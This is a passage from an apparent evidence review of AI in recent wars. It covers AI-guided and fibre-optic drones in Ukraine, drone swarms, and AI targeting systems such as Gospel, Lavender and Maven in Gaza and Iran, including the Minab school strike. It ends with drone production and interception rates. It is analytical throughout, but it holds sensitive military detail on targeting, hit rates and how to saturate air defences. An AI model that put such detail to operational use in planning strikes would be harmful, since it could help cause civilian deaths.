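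This log covers only one team, which may have been better than most. Jajcay writes that the vast majority of its sorties were against targets that another weapon, usually a mortar or a reusable drone, had already hit. A vehicle that can no longer move is presumably easier to hit, and hitting it again adds less damage. Counts of hits can therefore exaggerate both the crews' skill and the destruction they cause.

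The value for money of AI targeting also depends on a team's hit rate without it. Jajcay puts the cost of a sortie at about $500. Max Makarchuk, head of AI at Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence technology accelerator, estimates that simple AI targeting adds $150 per drone, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*. If the software raised the hit rate from 15% to 75%, the cost per hit would fall from about $3,300 to $870. For a team that already hit 43% of the time, reaching 75% would cut the cost per hit from about $1,160 to $870, a saving of a quarter. UNITED24 Media quotes the chief executive of The Fourth Law, a company that makes such software, as claiming that its module makes strikes two to four times as effective and adds only 10% to the cost.

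### Why both armies turned to cables

Three months after Bondar's study, the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) found that neither side had used AI drones at scale. A Ukrainian manufacturer who had tested such drones for almost two years said in May 2025 that the technology was still "raw". It normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but was mediocre on the small ones at the front, which struggled to follow moving targets. Russia had similar problems. Footage published in January 2024 showed one of its Lancet-3 drones lock on to an armoured vehicle, veer away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris.

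Ukrainian soldiers gave Euromaidan Press a similar account later in 2025. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit, said trees confuse the software and that it can mistake puddles for vehicles. He found it most useful when a target was already burning. Demand had collapsed once before, in mid-2024, after a company sold cheap kits without training and units saw them fail.

These reports are consistent with Bondar's figures if her interviewees were describing good software, set up properly and used against large vehicles in the open. The software could then achieve a 70–80% success rate under favourable conditions, but an army that gave it to every unit would have a lower success rate.

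Both armies also avoid jamming in a simpler way, by steering drones until impact through a thin fibre-optic cable that unrolls behind them. By September 2026, 70% of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used were fibre-optic, up from about a fifth (Vivdych, 2026, *20% to 70%*). The cable can snag, and in 2025 a drone with ten kilometres of it cost about twice as much as a radio-controlled one.

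Given the success of fibre-optic drones, a fair test of autonomy would compare AI-guided drones with them. Much of the improvement that Bondar's interviewees credited to AI may have come from no longer needing a radio link, and a cable also removes that need while leaving a person in control. Compared with fibre-optic drones, the software's advantages would mainly be easier operator training, freedom from the cable and better steering in the last seconds.

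### The evidence by late 2026

In September 2026 Ukraine announced what it called the first large-scale test of automatic guidance under a single scenario. According to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones*, seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. A company passed if it scored at least two hits in three attempts, and six of the seven did.

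The six successful companies scored at least 12 hits in a test with at most 21 attempts, so the overall hit rate was at least 57%. That is good evidence that the software had overcome some of its trouble with moving targets. But it doesn't confirm the 75% figure. If every company's drones had a true hit rate of 75%, about six of the seven companies would pass on average, but at 60%, six or more would still pass nearly a quarter of the time. The ministry didn't report any jamming or any comparison with pilots who steered by hand, so we can't tell from the test how much the software added.

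In an earlier trial, FPV drones from eight manufacturers faced several kinds of jamming, and some completed every task (LB.ua, *Міноборони протестувало нове покоління FPV-дронів*, 2026). The trial did not test autonomy, and the announcement gave no hit rates.

The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine also said that successful strikes with AI guidance had increased tenfold since the start of the year, but it didn't say how many there were. Ukraine's verified drone hits of all kinds rose from about 105,800 in January to 252,460 in August, according to UA.News' *Since the beginning of the year, the defense forces have struck* (2026). The AI-guided share of hits therefore roughly quadrupled, which could mean a rise from 1% to 4% or from 10% to 40%. A Ukrainian official says in The Strategist that more than 70 AI and computer vision systems are in use at the front, but a count of systems doesn't show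 how many drones carry them.

Ukraine's commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, reported more than 304,000 drone missions and about 81,500 targets struck in one November, according to Censor.NET's *At this stage of war, drones account for about 60%*. Dividing targets struck by missions gives 27%, but this isn't a hit rate because the missions include reconnaissance and other flights not meant to hit anything.

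The Ukrainian totals are more informative about damage per hit. By mid-November 2026, Ukraine had counted more than two million drone hits that year and more than 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously wounded by drones, about one for every six hits. These figures may be biased because Ukraine is a party to the war. Many of the hits were also on equipment, and soldiers at the front spread out and take cover. Aguirre's assumption of one death per hit still looks much too high for attacks on an army, though drones sent against a crowd could kill far more people per hit.

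The clearest change since 2025 is that some drones now search for their own targets. In May 2026, experts told the BBC that Ukraine was sending its Hornet drones towards an area where software then identified and tracked Russian vehicles. Nick Brown of Janes said Ukraine could launch hundreds of them at areas more than 100 miles away (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no person approves the attack, a Hornet is an autonomous weapon system. Ukraine's defence ministry says a human still decides whether to strike, which may mean approving each target or only ordering the launch.

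The fair comparison for these drones is with a pilot searching from 100 miles away over a radio link. Without the software, many of the strikes might not happen at all. The software's benefit could be larger than any gain Bondar's interviewees described, but nobody has published a hit rate for these drones.

Russia now uses AI on its Molniya and Geran attack drones. Rob Lee, an American analyst, says target recognition still makes many errors (UNN's *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). Better recognition can help only the drones that get through, and Ukraine says it stopped about 91% of the Molniya and Lancet drones launched in one autumn week (UA.News' *The Ukrainian Armed Forces neutralized nearly 91% of Russian "Molniya" and "Lancet"*).

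Pilots still control most of the National Guard's drones through a cable. Kasapoglu, writing for the Hudson Institute in 2026, nevertheless describes the drone war as "fought at machine speed and dictated by algorithms". That may be a fair description of how both armies gather and share data, but it overstates software's role in the strikes themselves.

### Swarms and the number of drones per pilot

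Russell's argument depends less on hit rates than on how many drones one person can control. Reports of "swarms" in Ukraine can mislead on this point. In CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* (2025), Samuel Bendett, who studies Russian military robotics, says people use the word for any group of drones, and that each drone in the group almost always has at least one operator.

A few cases come closer to a real swarm. By 2025, Ukrainian forces had flown more than a hundred missions using software from the company Swarmer that lets a group of drones determine which one strikes first and adapt if one fails. The Institute for the Study of War described a Russian drone that flew in test groups of two to six, with 30 to 50 launched a day. It reportedly selected its own targets and didn't need an operator to approve the strike. If so, autonomous weapons have been used in combat, but in groups thousands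 of times smaller than the ones Russell and Aguirre fear.

According to Euromaidan Press, human pilots struggle to operate more than five drones at once, while AI systems could control hundreds. To fly 1,000 drones at once, an army would need 1,000 pilots if each controlled one drone, 200 if each controlled five, or ten if each controlled a hundred. The war provides evidence for the first two ratios, but the third is a projection.

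The ratio matters most to an attacker who wants to strike everywhere at once, because an army that can spread its attacks over months can reuse its pilots. Jajcay's team needed about 15 minutes from a request to a strike in good conditions, so a pilot who flew ten sorties a day could fly 300 in a month. Ukraine reached 257,000 hits in October 2026 while, by its own account, people still decided on the strikes. A large state can inflict enormous damage without replacing its pilots, though Russell is right that they limit the size of a sudden attack.

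### Operation Spiderweb

In Operation Spiderweb in early June 2025, Ukraine used small drones to attack Russian bombers parked at air bases far from the front. The drones had some AI on board, but the raid may not show what autonomous warfare will look like.

Lyuba Shipovich, head of the Ukrainian drone-training organisation Dignitas, told Euromaidan Press that the AI served "mainly to stabilize the drone in flight and support the operator". She said it kept the drones under control over long distances and made no decisions about targets. This is one outside expert's account, and Ukraine has reasons to keep the details secret. If she is right, the software probably raised the share of drones that reached and hit an aircraft, perhaps by a lot, because a distant pilot would have struggled to control an unsteady drone over a poor connection.

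Most of the damage had causes other than AI. A parked bomber is large, stands still and costs many thousands of times as much as an FPV drone, so even a low hit rate would have been worthwhile. People chose the targets and brought the drones within reach of them, and this planning produced the high damage per hit that sets the raid apart in the four-factor estimate. A similar raid without AI might have lost more drones and still destroyed bombers.

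### A test that could settle the question

In a fair trial, testers would randomly switch the autonomy software on or off for each flight, keeping the drone model, crews, targets and jamming the same. They would count every drone that crews tried to launch, record damage as well as hits, and include fibre-optic drones as a third group.

Such a trial can be small if the software has a large effect. By the usual statistical standards, about 40 flights with the software and 40 without would probably be enough to distinguish a hit rate of 75% from Jajcay's 43%. The testers would need nearly 400 of each to distinguish 60% from 50%.

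Ukraine verifies more than 8,000 hits a day, but these combat records can't reliably show how much autonomy raises hit rates, because crews choose when to use the software. It will look less effective than it is if they save it for heavily jammed areas, and more effective if they use it mostly on burning vehicles, as Volkov's experience suggests they might.

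## Whether AI target selection increased destruction in Gaza and Iran

In the wars in Gaza and Iran, the disputed software helped officers choose targets, and ordinary aircraft and missiles carried out the attacks. Such decision-support systems could increase the number of weapons launched if an air force has aircraft and bombs to spare but not enough targets, though they don't make a bomb more accurate.

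Software that speeds up target selection lets an air force bomb more only if its aircraft, crews and munitions can hit more targets than its staff approve. If it could hit 300 targets a day but its staff approved only 100, software that tripled approvals would triple the bombing. If the staff already approved 300, the same software would only make the list longer. There is fairly good evidence that Israel ran short of targets in earlier campaigns in Gaza, but much less evidence that the United States was short of them in Iran. In Gaza, Israel also loosened its rules on what to bomb, so the effect of the software there is hard to isolate.

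### Israeli strikes with and without the Gospel

Israel began bombing Gaza on 7 October 2023, after the Hamas-led attack that day. One Israeli military system, the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew), generates lists of buildings and other structures to attack, according to Human Rights Watch (2024). The Israeli military confirmed this in general terms on 2 November 2023, when its spokesperson said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", according to +972 Magazine's *'A mass assassination factory'*.

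The spokesperson also said that Israel had attacked 15,000 targets in the first 35 days. The magazine compared this with four earlier campaigns, and dividing its figures by the length of each campaign gives these rates:

| Campaign in Gaza | Days | Targets struck | Targets per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008–2009 | 22 | 3,400 | 155 |
| 2012 | 8 | about 1,500 | 188 |
| 2014 | 51 | 5,266–6,231 | 103–122 |
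| 2021 | 11 | 1,500 | 136 |
| 2023, to 10 November | 35 | 15,000 | 429 |

Intelligence officers who had served in the earlier campaigns told +972 anonymously that the air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks in 2014 and ten days in 2021. If they are right, a system that supplied more targets would have let the bombing continue. A shortage of aircraft was less likely in Gaza than in most wars, because the armed groups there had no real air defences, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out.

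But Israel already had AI for finding targets in 2021. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it produced 100 new targets a day during that year's campaign. Israel still struck fewer targets a day in 2021 than in 2008 or 2012, and the officers said it ran out of targets anyway. The government may have wanted a smaller campaign in 2021, and the software may have improved by 2023, but having the software was evidently not enough to raise the rate of bombing.

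If the Gospel produced 100 targets a day, it would have supplied 3,500 of the 15,000 targets that Israel struck in 35 days. Others came from a list that the military had built up before the war. Nobody has published how many of the targets were found by people without the software.

Kochavi also said that the military had at times created only 50 targets a year in Gaza, which would make 100 a day a 730-fold increase. His figure of 50 may describe quiet years, but it can't describe how fast the staff worked during a war. Israel struck more than 5,000 targets in 2014, which would have taken a century to find at 50 a year.

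A senior official told the Jerusalem Post in 2023 that AI had enabled the military, for the first time, to generate targets faster than it attacked them. If that was still true once the war began, the supply of targets no longer limited the number of strikes, and even faster software would not have increased it.

### Looser rules on what to bomb

Some of the increase came from a wider definition of a target. Israel struck 2,687 targets in the first five days and classed 1,329 of them as "power targets", which +972 describes as high-rises, universities, banks and government offices. It had struck nine power targets in the whole 2021 campaign. Intelligence sources told the magazine the main purpose of such strikes was to pressure civilians. The air force's chief of staff said each strike had a legitimate military target.

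Without the power targets, the rate in those five days falls from 537 a day to 272. That is still 45% above the 2012 rate, but it removes most of the difference from earlier campaigns. The Gospel may have helped to connect particular buildings with Hamas, although officers hardly needed it for that. One former intelligence official said, "There is no building that does not have something of Hamas in it."

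The military also began to attack the homes of junior Hamas members. A security official told +972 that it had not regularly marked these homes for bombing in the past. Israel put Hamas's membership at about 30,000, so the new policy could have added tens of thousands of possible targets. The software and the policy would have reinforced each other, because the military needed both to find the homes and to permit strikes on them.

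These invented numbers illustrate how strong this combined effect could be. Suppose analysts could find 20% of 30,000 homes and commanders would approve attacks on 10% of those, which gives 600 targets. If software raised the share found to 80%, there would be 2,400. If commanders approved every home but analysts still found only 20%, there would be 6,000. Both changes together would give 24,000, a much larger increase than the two separate increases combined. There is no single correct answer to how much of the bombing was due to AI, because in this example the software adds 1,800 targets if commanders approve 10% of the homes found and 18,000 if they approve all of them.

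The extra targets were also less valuable. One source said that many of the Hamas members whose homes the military marked "don't really matter for anything". Strikes further down such a list achieve less militarily but endanger the families in the houses just as much.

### The dispute over Lavender

Lavender, another Israeli system, rates people in Gaza by their suspected connection to armed groups, according to Human Rights Watch. A third tool, "Where's Daddy?", is meant to determine when a target is in a particular place so that the military can attack there.

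Most of the detail about Lavender comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to +972 for an investigation published in April 2024. According to Fortune (2024), which could not verify their account, they said the system gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from one to 100 and at one point listed as many as 37,000 people. They also said the military knew the system was wrong about 10% of the time. According to the passage that Longreads (2024) quotes, one source spent about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male.

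The Israeli military (IDF) denies much of this. It told the Guardian that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said IDF directives require analysts to examine each target independently.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to. A database that combines many sources could still produce a ranking that hurried officers treated as a list of targets. The IDF describes the checks its directives require, whereas the officers describe what they did in practice, so both could be telling the truth. RUSI says that outsiders can't verify the reports without access to the systems, but that the large number of strikes supports the view that people did not analyse each target thoroughly.

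However, the military could probably have spent longer on each name if commanders had been willing to bomb more slowly. At 20 seconds each, reviewing 37,000 names would take one officer about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 100 officers working 40 hours a week about nine weeks, and the military's centre for producing targets has hundreds of officers and soldiers. Truthdig's *Israel Using AI to Write Kill Lists in Gaza* describes Lavender as a way to remove the "human bottleneck", which was partly the time that people needed to check for mistakes.

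If one name in ten was wrong, a list of 37,000 contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. Yet the rules on bystanders could have led to more deaths than these errors. RUSI reports an alleged limit of 15–20 civilian deaths for each low-ranking militant. In 100 strikes on such people, about ten would be aimed at the wrong person, while the limit would permit up to 2,000 bystander deaths. The actual number would be lower, since 20 is a maximum, and the IDF says it assesses the expected harm of each strike individually. But if the reported limit is real, it would have allowed very many civilian deaths even if Lavender had made no mistakes.

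RUSI concludes that Israel used AI to expand and speed up its targeting rather than to refine it, and blames human choices for the failures. That conclusion fits the evidence better than the idea that the software caused the destruction by itself. But AI probably contributed, because commanders who wanted to bomb on that scale would have found it harder to keep up the pace without it.

### The strike counts in Iran

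The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, called its part of the campaign Operation Epic Fury. The campaign ended with a ceasefire in April, although smaller American strikes continued into November, according to The Vanguard USA's *U.S. Jets Strike IRGC Missile Site on Iran's Qeshm Island* (2026).

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, as Defense One (2026) reported from military statements. The total had passed 1,250 after 48 hours, according to Naval Today's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), and 1,700 after 72 hours, according to Phillips (2026), in *US unleashes Operation Epic Fury, strikes 1,700 Iran targets in 72 hours*. Later official totals make it possible to follow the pace over the whole campaign:

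| End of period | Total targets struck | Average per day since the previous total |
|---|---|---|
| 24 hours | over 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 48 hours | over 1,250 | 250 |
| 72 hours | over 1,700 | 450 |
| 10 days | over 5,000 | 470 |
| 13 days | about 6,000 | 330 |
| 29 days | over 11,000 | 310 |
| 38 days | over 13,000 | 220 |

The ten-day total comes from Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*, and the last three come from CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and later fact sheets. Most of the totals are rounded minimums, so the daily rates are rough. They broadly match an estimate by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, cited in Pigman's *AI at war* (2026), that the campaign settled at 300–500 targets a day after three weeks.

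The high count on the first day is weak evidence about AI, because a country that chooses when to start a war can spend months preparing its first target list by hand and have every aircraft and missile ready at once. The fall to about a quarter of that rate on the second day is more informative. If a lack of targets had limited the attacks, software that could produce a new list within minutes should have kept the second day close to the first. A shortage of ready aircraft, crews and ships is a more likely explanation, since aircraft need maintenance, crews need rest and ships have to reload. Commanders may also have slowed down to see what the first attacks had achieved.

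The number of flights provides a second, weaker test. By 28 March, CENTCOM had counted more than 11,000 combat flights and more than 11,000 targets. By 1 April the totals were 13,000 flights and 12,300 targets, according to Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). That is about one target per flight, as one would expect if strikes depended on the number of aircraft in the air. However, some combat flights drop no bombs, and ships and ground launchers hit some of the targets. Between the two counts, flights rose by about 2,000 but targets struck rose by only about 1,300. Targets may have been getting scarcer, though rounding could explain much of the gap.

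President Trump reportedly said on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target". American forces had struck about 5,500 targets by that day, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* (2026), and they struck some 7,500 more over the next four weeks. Trump may have been exaggerating, and some of the later strikes may have hit the same sites again. The published totals don't separate new sites from repeated strikes. But if the original list was almost used up, AI could have added most during those four weeks.

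American forces had attacked on a fairly similar scale before such software existed. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the first 24 hours of the Iran war were "nearly double the scale" of the opening of the Iraq war in 2003, according to Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* (2026). He did not say whether he meant targets, aircraft or bombs. If the forces had been otherwise equal, AI could account for at most that near doubling. But Central Command described its force in 2026 as the largest concentration of American firepower in the region in a generation, so additional aircraft and missiles may explain part of the increase.

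### Maven, Claude and claims about speed

The main American targeting software in the war was the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. It grew out of a 2017 Pentagon project that searched drone footage for objects of interest. According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), the system now combines radar signals, satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture, helps identify targets, and suggests which unit should attack them and with what weapon. After an attack, it can use damage reports to draw up a new list of targets.

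Maven also includes Claude, a language model from Anthropic, which was by then in dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its technology. Pigman says that Claude lets people use Maven in ordinary language, and Vision of Humanity (2026), a site run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, says that it turns intelligence reports into plain language. The Washington Post's sources gave it a larger role, saying that Maven, "powered by Claude", suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Even this account doesn't separate Claude's contribution from Maven's other software, some of which was recognising objects in images years before Claude was added.

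Cooper confirmed on 11 March that his forces were using advanced AI tools, without naming any. "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot," he said. By that description, Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon system. Cooper did not say in that statement how long people had to make each decision or how often they rejected an AI proposal.

He also said that AI could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds. Alex Karp, Palantir's chief executive, claims that a system that shortens the time from detection to attack in this way makes an adversary obsolete. Karp is selling the system, and both Palantir and the Pentagon declined to tell Pigman how it had performed in the war. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer called the system "revolutionary", but he was speaking at a Palantir conference.

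Officials involved in an internal Pentagon investigation gave better evidence, since they had no product to sell and were explaining a failure. They said that preparing lists of proposed targets had taken staff hours in past conflicts, and that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes before the attack on Iran. But saving a few hours makes little difference when the target is a headquarters that has stood in the same place for years, though it matters much more when the target is a missile launcher that will drive away.

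Vision of Humanity describes an exercise in which 20 soldiers using Maven handled a targeting workload that had needed 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion. If that result holds in war, targeting would need a hundredth of the staff, but this does not mean that bombing would increase a hundredfold. The next goal was 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or 24,000 a day. If each decision were a target, that would be 24 times the number of strikes on the busiest day of the war. Planners would run out of aircraft long before they reached that rate.

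Cooper gave no number of decisions, so his remarks didn't confirm that the military had reached this goal, although Vision of Humanity says they seemingly did.

### The school at Minab

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation published by the Los Angeles Times. Iran said 168 children had died, and Vision of Humanity gives a total of 175 dead.

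The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images indicate that walls separated it from the compound by 2017, and images from 2018 show a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the school as a military facility.

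Early reports discounted the role of AI. In March, officials told the New York Times that the mistake was human error and unlikely to have come from new technology. Bloomberg reported in September, citing unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry, that staff had entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and that it was among the targets recommended for the first day. The officials said some people at Central Command had relied too much on the software, expecting it to flag out-of-date intelligence.

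The officials also described failures unrelated to AI. The administration wanted an overwhelming first attack, which left less time to check targets. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, and Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Nobody from those teams reviewed the school, although such reviews had become routine. The officials could not say whether a review would have caught the mistake.

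Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The error was in the database before Maven used it, which partly supports this defence, and a planner working by hand from the same database might well have chosen the school too. But a planner with several hours might also have looked at a recent image. According to the officials, Maven contributed by speeding up the work and giving people false confidence that it had been checked. There is no evidence that the software itself mistook the school for a barracks.

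The evidence for even this limited role is still second-hand. The Pentagon has not released its report, and in October officials planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. United Nations investigators have found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. They said the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target, which is a finding about people's duties rather than the software.

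By April, the Human Rights Activists News Agency, a US-based group, had counted more than 1,700 civilian deaths in Iran, nearly a tenth of them from the strike. Even if American strikes caused all of those deaths, that is about one for every eight American targets. In Gaza, 11,078 people had died by 11 November 2023, according to United Nations data, or about three for every four targets. Subtracting 3,000 fighters, the Israeli military's highest estimate, leaves about one civilian death for every two targets, four times the Iranian rate. Both counts are uncertain, and Gaza is much more crowded than most of Iran. But both militaries used software to find targets, so the difference must come largely from where they bombed, what they chose to hit and how many bystanders they were prepared to kill.

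### Records that would settle the question

Both militaries could answer most of these questions by releasing their targeting logs, with sensitive details removed. For each target, a log would need to show whether software or a person proposed it, how long people reviewed it, whether they rejected it, and when an aircraft or missile struck it. A long queue of approved targets waiting for aircraft would mean software had not increased the number of strikes. If the queue was often empty while armed aircraft stood ready, each extra target the software found could have led to another strike.

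The share of Lavender's names that human reviewers rejected would show how much the reviews achieved. If 10% of the names were wrong, careful reviewers should have rejected roughly one in ten. A rejection rate near zero would support the officers who called themselves a rubber stamp, while a rate near 10% would support the IDF. Because reviewers can also reject the wrong names, independent analysts could then recheck a random sample of the approved ones.

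The bills before Congress would require the Pentagon to submit its report on Minab, but a report on one strike can't show how often such errors occurred. Palantir has since added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind each target, and a person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. The Pentagon could run this check on the original target list for 28 February, using only the information available that day, to see whether it flags the school and how many other targets it flags.

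## Whether defences and factories can keep pace

In Iran, American forces probably ran short of ready aircraft before targets. An attacker with cheap drones is similarly limited by how many drones factories can build and how many survive the defences. Factories now make far more drones than Maas and colleagues expected, though most have a short range. Ukraine still stops most of Russia's long-range drones but very few of its ballistic missiles.

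### How many drones the factories make

Maas and colleagues doubted that anyone could soon obtain millions of lethal drones, partly because a 2019 forecast said the world would buy about 2,000 attack drones in ten years. In 2025 alone, Russia launched about 32,000 long-range one-way attack drones at Ukraine, 16 times the ten-year forecast. Most were Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself. The total comes from Anokhin's *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine* (2026) and includes estimates for the months before September. The forecast was probably about large, reusable aircraft, so it may have been roughly right about those while missing the cheap weapons that armies bought instead.

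Output of small drones is much higher. *Autonomous Systems Wage War* reports that President Putin said in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in the past year, and Davis puts Ukraine's capacity at four million a year. On Aguirre's assumptions, killing a million people would take two million drones, which Ukraine could build in six months. The number of drones needed is therefore no longer a convincing obstacle for a large state at war.

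But most of these drones fly only short distances, so an attacker would have to bring them close to their victims. Ukraine smuggled 117 drones into Russia for Operation Spiderweb. Moving two million would take about 17,000 operations of that size.

Long-range drones avoid this problem, but factories make far fewer of them. Russia launched 6,473 in October 2026, and at that rate it would take 26 years to launch two million. The production argument therefore still holds for drones that can reach a distant city unaided. Drone counts also don't show whether factories could make enough explosives to arm them all.

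Production of long-range drones can still grow quickly. Anokhin found that Russian launches stayed roughly level in the second half of 2025, and suggested that factories had reached their limit or lacked essential components. He also thought a shortage of trained operators might have contributed, since more of the drones now carry a camera and a radio link. Such a shortage would support Russell's claim that the number of pilots limits the size of an attack. But by official Ukrainian counts, which may not be fully comparable, Russia launched 3,065 strike drones in December 2025 and more than twice as many in October 2026.

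China helps make this growth possible. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation, a German political foundation, calls it the most important supporter of Russia's drone production, and CSIS's *Drone Saturation* mentions reports that China makes long-range attack drones for Russia. The United States used a cheap one-way drone called LUCAS in February 2026, according to *Analysis Of Shahed Drones From Ukraine To The Middle East* (2026), but an earlier American plan to deploy thousands of inexpensive drones had fallen short of expectations by late 2025. Russia and Ukraine have expanded fastest because they are at war, but both have much smaller economies than China or the United States, so their output is a poor guide to the most that a great power could build.

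Ukraine may already launch more long-range drones than Russia does. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down more than 122,000 Ukrainian drones in the first eleven months of 2026, according to Kommersant's *В ноябре над Россией сбили 15,8 тыс. дронов* (2026). Owl Insight's *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (2026) describes the ministry's data as almost certainly heavily manipulated, but even half the claimed number would be close to what Russia launched at Ukraine in the same period.

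### What share gets through in Ukraine

Russian drones got through more often as 2025 went on. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation found that Ukraine intercepted 98% of long-range drones in February but only 80% in October, so the share getting through rose tenfold, from 2% to 20%. The interception rate was 81% in December, according to Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine's "counter-UAS interception rate fell from 84% in November to 81%*.

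The rate recovered in early 2026 and then fell again, from about 92% in June to 87% in July, as Russia switched to jet-powered Shaheds, according to Quwa's *Ukrainian Defence News*. In October, Ukraine stopped 89% of ordinary Shaheds but only 66% of the jet-powered ones, according to Ukrainian General Staff figures in UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). In the last full week of November it stopped 77% of the jet-powered ones, according to UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. That week 255 jet-powered Shaheds got through, compared with only about 70 other drones, according to *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026).

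| Period | Weapons counted | Launched | Stopped | Share stopped | Who counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Shahed-type drones and decoys | 54,538 | 47,275 | 87% | Official Ukrainian figures, compiled by Anokhin |
| October 2026 | Strike drones | 6,473 | 4,859 | 75% | General Staff |
| November 2026 | Drones and decoys | 6,421 | 5,284 | 82% | Air Force, compiled by Owl Insight |
| 22–28 November 2026 | Jet-powered Shaheds | 1,126 | 871 | 77% | General Staff |
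| 22–28 November 2026 | Other drones and decoys | about 785 | about 715 | 91% | General Staff |
| September to 24 November 2026 | Ballistic and hypersonic missiles | 331 (estimate) | 26 | 8% | Air Force for those stopped, outside analysts for launches |

The rows are not fully comparable, partly because some include decoys, which carry little or no explosive. In October the Ukrainian Air Force counted 7,143 Shaheds and decoys stopped, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October* (2026). That is about 2,300 more than the General Staff's count of strike drones alone. If those 2,300 were all decoys and no decoys got through, including them would raise the October interception rate from 75% to 82%. Much of the apparent improvement between October and November could therefore be due to the two bodies counting different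 things. The improvement against jets is better evidence, because the General Staff reported both rates.

The General Staff counts drones that Ukraine jammed as well as those it shot down, and a jammed drone may still crash into something. Anokhin treats every drone that Ukraine failed to stop as a hit. His total of 7,263 hits in 2025 is probably too high, since some of those drones must have missed or broken down.

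All the figures for weapons stopped come from Ukraine. Its government might exaggerate its success to reassure the public, but it also has a reason to publicise failures because it is asking allies for more interceptor missiles. Its officials are less optimistic than some outside commentators. An aviation expert in UNN's *Ukraine intercepts up to 99% of Russian attack drones* estimated that 95–99% of conventional drones are stopped, several points above the official 91%.

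The jets are harder to stop because they fly at around 400 kilometres per hour, which leaves defenders less time to detect and reach them, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 4,700 air targets in September* (2026). Faster engines explain much of the recent fall in interception, and none of these figures is evidence that AI contributed to it. In the four-factor estimate, the share of weapons that survive has so far depended mainly on their speed and the defender's supplies.

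### Missiles in Ukraine and the Gulf

Ukraine stops so few ballistic missiles mainly because it lacks interceptors. It has been receiving about 12 interceptors a month for its American Patriot systems, according to UA.News' *Ukraine Receives Only 12 Patriot Missiles a Month, According to The Independent*. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Ukraine intercepted only 8% of Russian ballistic missiles in recent months* (2026) estimates that Russia launched about 120 ballistic and hypersonic missiles a month over the same autumn. Axe (2026), in *How can Ukraine defend against 190 ballistic missiles a month?*, thinks Russia can launch up to 190 a month.

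American factories make about 600 Patriot interceptors a year. Even if Ukraine received all of them and every one destroyed a missile, more than half of Russia's ballistic missiles would get through. These missiles don't need AI to reach their targets. Attackers who can afford missiles can evidently defeat a modern air defence that is short of interceptors, so autonomy is less important to them.

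Iran fired drones and missiles at Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026) counts the weapons that defenders detected from 1 to 8 March. They detected 1,206 on the first day, 867 of them drones, and then between 190 and 392 a day. The United Arab Emirates detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles over the eight days. CSIS interprets the pattern as a large first attack meant to overwhelm the defences, followed by a pace that Iran could sustain. American and Israeli attacks on Iranian launchers may also have slowed the pace.

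A count of detections is not enough to work out what share the defences stopped. Defending against large raids also carries the risk of hitting friendly aircraft. During the campaign, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for hostile aircraft.

### When there are more drones than interceptors

A defence that works well against small raids can fail against large ones. Suppose a defence can engage 100 drones in a night and destroys 90% of those it engages. If 100 drones arrive, 10 get through. Every drone beyond the first 100 also gets through, so if 200 arrive, 110 get through. Doubling the size of the raid multiplies the number that get through by eleven.

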